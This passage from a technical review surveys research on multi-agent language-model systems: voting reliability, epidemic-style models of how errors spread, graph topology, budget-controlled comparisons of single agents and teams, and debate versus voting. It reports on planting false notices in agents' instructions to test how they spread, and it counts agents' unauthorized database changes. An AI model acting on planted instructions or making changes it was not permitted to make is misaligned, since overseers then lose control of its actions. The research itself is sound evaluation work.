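Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote can't be right when every model is wrong, and that even a full set of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often this happens. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or about 5%, whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the size of the gap precisely, but its direction is a reason to be wary of relying on diversity scores.

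In practice, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best agent in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to tell which one. Results for code are better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a majority vote over three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Voting is therefore worth testing on the task at hand against the best available agent, rather than the average one.

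### From agent tests to system reliability

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for running that test. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that point to it. Here the events are failures of agents, of the voting step and of the whole system.

The developer sorts the inputs into kinds by difficulty, states how often each kind occurs in use, and tests each agent repeatedly on each kind. An agent that passes all its tests may still fail later, so the method calculates its failure rate under many different prior assumptions and keeps the lowest and highest results as an interval. This interval reflects uncertainty about the assumptions but not sampling variation.

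Next, the developer writes down which combinations of failures bring the system down. For three agents and a majority vote, the rule is

system failure = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *m*,

where *v* is the probability that the voting step itself fails and *m* the probability that at least two agents fail. However many agents vote, the result can't be lower than *v*. The program evaluates the network once with the low ends of all the agents' intervals and once with the high ends, then weights the results by how often each kind of input occurs. This gives an interval for the whole system.

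Tunctürk and colleagues applied the method to an agent that reads a chemical's page from the European Chemicals Agency and returns its official hazard codes. They tested GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that companies can host themselves, with ten runs per model on each of nine substances. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard code. On the other seven, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70.

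At the low ends for these harder substances, Gemini's failure rate is 10.2%, Qwen's is 42.3% and GPT-5-mini's is close to zero. The vote therefore fails mainly when Gemini and Qwen fail together, which happens 4.3% of the time (10.2% × 42.3%) if their failures are independent. The researchers assumed that the harder substances account for 80% of use. Weighting by that share and adding a voter failure rate of 0.1% gives a system failure rate of 3.6%.

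| Setup | Interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the separate agents | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from its own observed failures | 1.2–5.0% |
| Majority vote, calculated with a voter that fails 5% of the time | 8.3–10.8% |

Voting protected the system from its worst agent but did not clearly outperform the best one. If the voting step itself failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle agent. A team that can't tell in advance which agent is best may still want that protection from the worst one.

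The vote failed only once in practice, because of a detail that the network did not include. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the rule required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them omitted a code. In the other 36 runs in which a single model failed, the vote corrected the result.

The test covered only nine substances, and ten runs on one substance aren't ten independent tests. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once, the intervals became 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the vote, too wide to show a difference between them. The method also treats common-cause errors narrowly, by assuming that all three agents share a fraction of the best agent's failures, which the developer chooses. If the best agent almost never fails, this adjustment is close to zero whatever the fraction. Two weaker agents that share a blind spot could still outvote the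 best one more often than the method predicts.

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending a case to a human reviewer when the agents disagree, and adding the reviewer to the network with their own failure rate. They didn't test this. It would not catch common-cause errors, because agents that share a mistake agree with one another and never trigger the review.

### A model of spreading

The voting models assume that agents answer once, without seeing one another's answers. In a group chat, agents read each other's messages over many rounds, so an agent that has dropped an error can pick it up again. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process with equations from epidemiology.

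They follow one false claim, such as "the contract covers twelve visits". An agent has adopted the claim if it states it or relies on it. The adoption rate, *β*, is the probability that a message from one agent that holds the claim makes a reader adopt it in the next round. The correction rate, *δ*, is the probability that an agent drops the claim during a round. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

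*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 if it doesn't. The first part covers agents that held the claim and kept it, and the second covers new adoptions. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one incoming message succeeds. With an adoption rate of 0.2 and two neighbors that certainly hold the claim, it is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

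While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies, and the error grows if

*β* × *λ* > *δ*,

where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, the table of all the *a*ᵢⱼ. The eigenvalue is the factor by which exposures multiply per round once the spread has settled into a steady pattern. In a fully connected group of five, each agent's message reaches four others, so the factor is 4. In a star, the hub's message reaches four workers, but a worker's message reaches only the hub. It takes two rounds to multiply by four, which makes a factor of 2 per round.

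For five agents with two-way links and a correction rate of 0.3, the thresholds are as follows.

| Topology | Largest eigenvalue | Adoption rate above which an error grows |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.73 | about 0.17 |
| Star | 2 | 0.15 |
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.075 |

The matrix has to describe who reads whom, rather than who can call whom. Microsoft's group chat broadcasts replies to all agents, so its threshold is that of a fully connected network, which is half that of a star.

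### Growth is different from harm

A one-way chain has an eigenvalue of zero because messages only move forward. Multiplying zero by any adoption rate gives zero, so the condition never predicts growth, but an error can still reach the end of the chain. If the first of five agents makes a false claim, each later agent has a 90% probability of adopting it from the one before, and each agent runs once, the last agent adopts the claim 66% of the time (0.9⁴). One wrong figure is enough to make the payer send the wrong amount, even if the number of agents that hold it never multiplies.

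An error can keep growing only if the workflow contains a cycle. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) includes a general proof that a graph's largest eigenvalue is zero if it has no cycles, one if its cycles don't overlap, and more than one if they do. Adding one conditional loop to a pipeline therefore raises the eigenvalue from zero to one, and an error can then grow if agents adopt it faster than they correct it. On a one-way path, an error can still become more common for a while before it dies out, as *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) demonstrates for spreading processes in general. During that time, an invoice workflow may make a payment based on the error.

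Several other models of language-model teams use the eigenvalue test, but what the result means depends on how their designers set up the matrix. *Contagion Networks* (2026) models how preferences spread among agents that evaluate work, and it treats each agent as fully influencing itself. The paper acknowledges that any influence between agents therefore pushes the eigenvalue above one. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the test by unrolling the rounds into a one-way graph and adding up the effects along every path.

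### The tests in From Spark to Fire

Xie and colleagues first fitted their equation to the spread of a meaningless codeword among five agents. They ran each topology 20 times, for five rounds per run, and the fitted curves closely matched the observed spread. In the one-way chain, the codeword reached 92% of the agents, even though the condition predicts no growth there.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted two numbers, the adoption and correction rates, to fit four points on each curve. The best-fitting adoption rate was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the fully connected group. It should have been about the same in all three if it described only the agents. A developer who measured it in a chain would badly misjudge the other two. The best-fitting correction rates were between 0 and 0.025, but an agent has little reason to correct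 a codeword.

In the second test, Xie and colleagues used a meaningful claim. They gave the first agent instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice that data had moved to a new source. They tested six toolkits, with teams of three or four agents. In the chains (LangChain and MetaGPT), the notice advanced one agent at a time. In the stars (LangGraph and CrewAI), it spread to the workers as soon as the hub adopted it. In the groups with a shared conversation (AutoGen and CAMEL), it reached every agent within three steps. By the end, every agent in five of the six teams had adopted the claim, and the adoption rate in LangChain's team was 89%. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

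These figures probably overstate how fast an ordinary mistake would spread. Language models learn to follow instructions, so an agent has more reason to trust a notice in its instructions than a doubtful number in another agent's message. The test also counts agents adopting the error, which doesn't necessarily make the final result wrong.

Where the error began mattered a great deal in the two stars.

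| Toolkit | Infection rate when the error began at the hub | Infection rate when it began at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

The equation also predicts that an error at the hub is more dangerous than one at a worker, but by a smaller margin than the measurements show. For a star of four agents, it predicts that early growth from a hub error is about 1.7 times (√3) that from a worker error, while the measured rates differ by factors of 6 and 10. This is probably because the equation uses one adoption rate for all links. Workers may treat the hub's messages as orders, while the hub treats theirs as reports it can ignore. It therefore makes sense for a person with limited time to check the hub's messages to the workers before checking the workers' messages to the hub.

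Xie and colleagues also built a verification gate. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradictory ones to the sender. Depending on the setting, it also looks up uncertain claims, either all of them or only those from influential agents such as the hub. In a LangGraph star with planted false claims, the strictest setting lowered the share of agents that held the claim at the end from 80% to 4%. The fitted adoption rate fell from 0.42 to 0.04, but the fitted correction rate was zero, so the condition still predicted growth, which was too slow to matter before the run ended. The condition therefore gave a false alarm for this star, and it also missed the spread to 92% in the chain.

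The gate had little effect unless it could block messages. When the researchers turned off blocking but left detection running, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim in the final output, compared with 2.2% without any gate. The strictest setting also used more tokens, about 58,000 for each usable and uninfected result, compared with 21,000 for the fastest setting.

### Can one graph be both reliable and resistant?

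Links between agents let them compare answers, but also let errors spread to more agents. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a single graph can support comparison while limiting the spread of errors.

One model of reliability assumes that each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and one from each neighbor, and that all these answers are independent. In an example with 32 agents, where each answer is right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbors for its vote to reach the target of 90% accuracy.

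A graph is resistant when a mistaken agent misleads fewer than one other agent on average. The example assumes that a mistaken agent exposes each neighbor 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If a third of exposures lead to adoption, an agent with *k* neighbors misleads *k* × 0.12 × 1/3 others, which is below one as long as *k* is less than 25. Graphs in which every agent has between 16 and 24 neighbors then meet both requirements. If two thirds of exposures lead to adoption, the limit falls to 12 neighbors and no graph meets both. If only a sixth do, every graph is resistant and the developer can choose by reliability alone.

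An error can spread widely even under the limit. In simulations by Niu and colleagues with 16 neighbors and one adoption in three, where each mistaken agent misleads 0.64 others on average, the error reached at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs. With 30 neighbors, it did so in 19.6% of runs.

The conflict between the two demands also depends on whether adding links increases total traffic. The calculation so far assumes that it does, with each new link carrying as much traffic as the old ones. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbors, adding links weakens each one, and the average number of agents misled stays the same at any density. A group chat that broadcasts full messages is closer to the first case.

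Niu and colleagues then ran six copies of grok-4.3, a model from xAI, on 36 invented tasks. Each prompt stated how reliable the agent's own source was and gave 80% as the reliability of any neighbor's report. One agent started with a false answer. When it had two, four or five neighbors, it misled an average of 0.67, 1.33 or 1.67 of them, a third in each case. The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the numbers in the prompts determined how often neighbors adopted the false answer. The experiment confirms that more links expose more agents, but it does not measure how readily agents believe each other when the prompt does not state how reliable each source is.

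The reliability half of the result is more fragile because it requires independent answers. Under Li and Hai's formula, if voters are right 65% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an unlimited number of neighbors would make an agent right only about 69% of the time. Reaching 90% would require a correlation below about 0.09. At the correlations Li and Hai measured, no graph would meet both of the example's demands, however rarely agents adopt one another's errors.

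### Where language-model agents break the assumptions

In chain, voting and spreading models, an answer is either right or wrong, or a claim is either adopted or not. Language models often do something in between. An agent may reject the figure of twelve visits but keep the total of 4,800 euros calculated from it, or repeat a doubtful claim with a warning that the next agent drops. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no measure can miss such partial adoption.

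The spreading models also assume rates are constant over time, although a claim that other work already depends on is probably harder to remove than a fresh one. Xie and colleagues tried to measure this by correcting the error at different steps. On average, a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. This shows how much work a late correction leaves to redo, but not that the agents resisted it more, since contaminated rounds would accumulate over time anyway.

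The product in Xie and colleagues' equation counts every message as a separate attempt to persuade. If three agents repeat the same misread figure, the agent reading them has three messages but only one piece of evidence, and a language model may not detect the difference. The equation also models an error as spreading outward from its starting point, but a common-cause error can appear in every agent in the first round, leaving no unaffected neighbor to object. In that case, the spreading models overestimate the chance of correction, much as the simple voting model overestimates the reliability of the majority.

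Xie and colleagues hold the graph's connection matrix fixed, which is a fair assumption for a pipeline but a poor one for handoff or Magentic, where language models choose the path during the run. An error can change that path. For example, if the matcher wrongly reports that the invoice agrees with the contract, it hands over to the payer, and the query agent that might have uncovered the mistake never runs. To represent this, the matrix would have to change along with the claim.

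An approval step could easily be added to these equations, either as a link that carries fewer errors or as one more component that can fail. Doing so requires the share of errors that a reviewer misses, which none of these models provides.

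## Experiments comparing architectures on the same tasks

To test whether a team of agents gets more work right than one agent would, researchers give the same tasks to a single agent and to several teams, and change only how the agents work together. If the tasks differ, the comparison can mislead. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for AI agents in which single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as multi-agent runs, because the type of task that needs the most tokens was in the single-agent set.

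*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with fixed scoring. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the tools and task prompts the same throughout. It covered 260 configurations, each combining one model, one architecture and one benchmark. The paper was first published in December 2025 and has since been revised.

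### One agent and four kinds of team

The teams differ in which agents can exchange messages:

- Independent: three agents work separately and send their results to an aggregator, which joins them together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralized: an orchestrator exchanges messages with three workers, which have no links to one another.
- Decentralized: three agents, each linked to both of the others, debate for three rounds.
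- Hybrid: an orchestrator is linked to every worker, and the workers also have some direct links.

The independent team is the concurrent pattern with a plain list as its output, and the centralized team is an orchestrator with workers. The decentralized team resembles a group chat in which no one chooses the speakers. Kim and colleagues didn't test a sequential pipeline or handoffs.

The formulas in the table give the approximate number of model calls, where *k* is the number of steps an agent can take, *n* the number of agents, *d* the number of debate rounds, *r* the number of orchestrator rounds and *p* the number of rounds of direct exchange between workers.

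| Architecture | Model calls | Average turns per task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | *k* | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | *nk* + 1 | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized | *dnk* + 1 | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized | *rnk* + *r* | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | 44.3 | 515% |

The single agent could take up to 10 steps. The centralized team had up to five rounds, and each of its three workers could take three steps per round, so the team could make up to 50 calls (5 × 3 × 3 + 5). The decentralized team could make up to 28.

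The overhead percentages are the increase in turns, each of which is one exchange of reasoning and response, although Kim and colleagues describe the overhead as messages between agents. For example, 27.7 turns are 285% more than 7.2. The independent agents have an overhead of 58% even though they sent one another no messages.

### Results by task

The success rates below are averages over the models.

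| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Answer a financial analyst's questions | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across many websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
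| WorkBench | Handle e-mail, calendars and other office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Carry out jobs on a command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |

Kim and colleagues read traces from Finance Agent and PlanCraft to find out why the results differ so much. On a finance question, a single agent searched the news, then company filings, and continued one step at a time without exploring broadly enough. In the centralized team, one worker analyzed news and regulation, another researched the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. None needed another's result to begin, and the orchestrator combined what they found.

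PlanCraft tasks are short, and each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary. The team used much of its budget on messages about the crafting.

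This explanation is plausible, but it comes from example traces the researchers examined after they knew the results. They also rated each benchmark's complexity from 0 to 1 and estimated that teams stop helping at about 0.40. Finance Agent, the teams' best task, is rated 0.407 and PlanCraft, their worst, is rated 0.419, so the rating can't distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a team depends on whether the parts of a task can proceed separately, but they don't measure this independently of how the teams performed.

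If they are right, the invoice office's four jobs resemble PlanCraft, while the three checks inside the matching job are more like Finance Agent.

The independent team had the worst result on five of the six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues left out voting and comparison to isolate the effect of working in parallel, so these results don't apply to concurrent agents with a majority vote or a careful aggregator.

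The average differences on the other benchmarks are small, but the effect can vary widely between models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the faults working alone and 35% in a centralized team, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 70% to 50%. Each of these figures, like those for Terminal-Bench, comes from only 20 tasks and is typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

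### Two measures of error

The study's most widely quoted figures are "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for the independent team and 4.4 for the centralized one. These don't mean that the teams gave 17 or 4 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent failed an average of about 53% of tasks across the first four benchmarks in the table, and 17 times as many failures would mean a failure rate above 900%.

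One of Kim and colleagues' two measures, the task-level factor, is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. They report a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, but their published average success rates imply slightly lower values, from 0.98 for the decentralized team to 1.18 for the independent team. The factor varies a lot by task. The independent team failed 1.9 times as often as a single agent on PlanCraft, while the centralized team failed 0.57 times as often on Finance Agent.

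The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, as are 7.8 for the decentralized team and 5.1 for the hybrid. They are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues give no formula for the estimate, and it is hard to reconcile with their classification of errors, in which the independent team has no coordination failures because its agents don't coordinate. The factor also did not predict success by itself once they accounted for the other measurements. The four factors are useful at most as a rough ranking of the designs.

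The two measures are easy to confuse. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), for example, describes the trace-level factors of 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of a team's error rate to a single agent's, which is the definition of the task-level factor. The trace-level factor also differs from the spread of errors that Yu and colleagues predict from measurements of how each agent responds to an error.

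The rates of particular errors are more useful to a designer. Agents sometimes failed to use something established earlier, the kind of mistake that loses the telephone order in the invoice example. The baseline rate of this error was 16–25%. It was 24% in the independent team and 8% in the centralized team, whose orchestrator combines the workers' findings. The hybrid team had the most coordination failures, at 12%, compared with 2% in the centralized team.

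### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model, the task and the team. In it, the effect of making a team larger is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, adding agents should help, and above it they should do harm.

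The exact threshold is very uncertain because the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The second number is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the dependence between results on the same benchmark. They still call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but a different number remains significant after that adjustment. It shows that success rates are higher on tasks where a single agent does well, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that teams help less on those tasks.

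The full equation accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates on configurations left out of the fitting. A much simpler one, which uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little predictive power.

The rule did correctly predict whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the revised study fitted the equation to data that included both benchmarks, and with 20 tasks per case, the best of four teams can beat the single agent by luck.

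Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out a further trap for anyone who checks the rule by plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's, so if the single agent is unlucky, its score falls and the apparent gain rises by the same amount. They prove that the measured slope approaches

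*λβ* − (1 − *λ*),

where *β* is the true slope and *λ* is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real ability. If *λ* is 0.8 and ability makes no difference to the gain, the slope will still be −0.2. Teams will then appear to help weak agents more even if they don't.

### Comparisons with equal budgets

A team can also do better than one agent simply because it uses more computing power. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes comparing a team with the best single agent on the same total computing budget. It counts a message of *m* tokens as about 2*m* tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. If five agents in a chain each use 1,000 tokens and pass on messages of 200, the total is 5 × 1,000 + 4 × 400, or 6,600 tokens, so the fair comparison is with one agent that has 6,600 tokens, not 1,000.

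Kim and colleagues report that all their systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but Yang and Shi object that the study describes no token limit on individual runs. The study's efficiency figures also raise doubts about whether token use was equal. The single agent and the centralized team had nearly the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), so with equal token use they would have had nearly the same success per token, but the single agent's was 3.1 times as high. Any extra computing by the teams would have favored them, so it can't explain their losses on PlanCraft, but it might explain part of their gains on Finance Agent.

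Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly. They used questions that require combining several facts, and limited the thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out its answer. The agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on two sets of questions for a single agent and two of the five team designs. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps for a series of workers.

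| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team could reason usefully. With larger budgets, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best, although debate often did slightly better with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions.

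Tran and Kiela support this result with a theorem from information theory. If *Y* is the right answer, *C* everything the single agent can read and *M* the messages that a team writes from it, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarizes. An ideal single agent should therefore do at least as well as a team that works from summaries. The theorem assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its text and that all the information is there from the start. It doesn't cover a team whose members search different sources, as in Finance Agent, and Tran and Kiela tested no agents with tools.

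They also tested what happens when a single agent can't use its text properly. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics. Dividing the work may therefore help with badly garbled input, but a long or cluttered document isn't a sufficient reason to divide it.

The single agent and the team often failed on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of 1,175 questions that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning, which sometimes helped it find an answer the single agent missed but sometimes led it to a wrong one.

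### A test in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on conversations in which a language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. In their centralized team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made the tool calls, and a policy advisor answered questions about the company's rules. They limited each team run to four times the tokens written in a fairly long single-agent run, which was considerably more than a single agent normally used.

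The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that met the basic technical requirements, by 11 to 81 percentage points, and tied in the other. In two of the 12, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will help, but the team still did worse by 13 and 22 points. About a third of the team's runs ended because it ran out of tokens. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent, in one case using 5.5 times as many tokens.

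The team had a serious design fault, however. The orchestrator was not given the definitions of the database agent's tools, so it sometimes ordered the agent to use tools that didn't exist. Only 25% of its orders to change something were executed exactly as written. Providing the definitions raised this to 72% (13 of 18 orders) in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this fix.

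The experiments also included a single agent that planned and reviewed its own steps under the team's token limit. In one telephone-company test, it succeeded in 36% of conversations, compared with 34% for the ordinary single agent and 12% for the team. The extra planning therefore doesn't explain the team's lower success rate. But this agent could see the tool definitions and the team's planner could not, so the loss may have come from either dividing the work or hiding the definitions from the planner.

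When a different model played the simulated customer, the team came out 10 points ahead in the one comparison that had been a tie. This was the only clear gain among the study's many comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

Yang and Shi also review work that takes cost into account. Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model five times and taking the most common answer, even though the teams cost up to ten times as much. By contrast, Kang and colleagues (2026) improved an airline agent's reliability by 6 to 12 points with a checker built to compare the agent's actions with the conversation and the rules. They didn't equalize the budgets, but the result suggests that a second agent with a narrow checking job may help more than a general division of labor.

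### Newer models and larger teams

Most of the models in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2025. They later ran three newer ones on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The two Gemini models gained much more than the older models had on average, although choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. For all three models, the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best.

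Results for Gemini 3 Flash show that a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Working alone, the model succeeded on 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 60% of those in Terminal-Bench, and no team beat it on either. In Yang and Shi's telephone-company test, it succeeded in 91% of conversations when working alone and 11% when working in a team. Tran and Kiela compared several generations of Gemini without a token limit and found that better models improved the results of both the single agent and the sequential team. The single agent usually did slightly better than the team.

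Tests of newer models therefore haven't overturned the main result that the benefit of a team depends on the task. None of these studies included a leading model from the second half of 2026, so it's unknown whether the gains and losses are still the same size. Better models may also cause new problems in teams. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models agree with one another more readily and correct fewer errors.

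Kim and colleagues also tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from centralized teams of more than five. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, which would leave each agent little room to reason within a fixed budget.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) argues that this limit on team size can be avoided. Its agents post messages to a shared datastore, and no orchestrator assigns jobs. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the diminishing returns in other systems to agents having to read an unlimited number of messages. If this is right, team size is limited more by how much each agent has to read than by the number of agents.

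### Performance and oversight

None of these experiments included a person who reviewed, paused or corrected a run. The researchers ranked architectures by whether the result was right and how much work it took, not by controllability or observability.

In Kim and colleagues' study, the single agent and the centralized team succeeded about equally often, but the team took nearly four times as many turns. A person reading the team's entire trace would have more to review. The orchestrator's written assignments might make it easier to see which agent made a mistake, but nobody tested whether this outweighs the extra reading.

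Yang and Shi's study is the closest to a test of control, because they counted changes to the database that the agent should not have made. There were 55 in 1,950 single-agent runs and 43 in as many team runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Runs that failed because the agent never made a necessary change rose from 126 with a single agent to 268 with a team. The policy advisor could only give advice when the orchestrator asked for it. Yang and Shi outlined a version that could veto actions but didn't test it. Xie and colleagues' verification gate had little effect unless it could block messages, which suggests that the power to veto might matter a great deal.

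A good performance score may conflict with good oversight. In the telephone-company test with GPT-5 nano, the team transferred 120 customers to a human agent, while the single agent transferred 79. The benchmark mainly scores whether the customer's device ends up in the right state, so a transfer usually counts as a failure, even when a company would prefer it to a wrong action.

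## Experiments on agents in group discussion

In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the decentralized team, whose agents debate, performed best on two of six benchmarks. That result doesn't show whether the debate helped or whether three agents just had more chances than one to find the answer. To separate these explanations, other researchers compare a group's answer after discussion with a vote over the answers its members gave beforehand.

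Discussion can give agents evidence they lacked. For example, if only one of five agents has opened the contract page that limits the number of visits, it can quote that page to the others. Discussion can also correct errors, because an agent that reads another's calculation may notice a mistake in its own. But agents may also copy one another's mistakes, which can remove the independence that makes a vote useful.

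### Debate compared with a vote

In the standard experiment, several agents, often copies of one model, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and writes a new answer, usually for two or more rounds. A majority vote over the final answers gives the group's result. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although in most versions no agent has to defend a side. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that researchers settled on this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

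Five agents that answer once and revise twice make 15 model calls, the same number as a vote over 15 separate answers. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent. Many experiments instead compare debate with a vote over the same agents' first answers, which uses much less compute. When the two tie in such a test, the vote is the better choice.

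The design goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used three copies of a ChatGPT model. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67% of the time, a vote among the three 69% and a debate 82%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the four-point gap between vote and debate is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. The vote needed three calls per question and the debate at least six, so extra computing may explain part of the gain. However, in some cases all the agents started with wrong answers and reached the right one after debating, which a vote over their first answers could not have done.

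*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared three debate systems with cheaper methods on seven sets of questions, mostly using GPT-3.5. No method scored highest on every set. On one set of medical exam questions, the best debate system scored 64% and Medprompt, which combines worked examples with a vote, scored 65%. On another, a vote over one model's repeated answers scored 78% and the best debate system scored 73%.

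They also found that how well debate works depends heavily on its settings. Telling one agent to agree with the other more often helped on medical questions but hurt on arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Asking for 90% agreement turned the worst debate system into the best on the medical exam, although they had chosen that setting using some of the same exam questions.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran the clearest test of what discussion itself contributes. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, then compared the copies' vote before the debate with their vote after it. The table gives average accuracy.

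| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds in which a central agent combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Debate reduced accuracy most on arithmetic with Qwen, where the first vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after five rounds was right only 67% of the time. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the first vote and the best debates were practically tied on the two benchmarks tested.

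### Why discussion alone may not help

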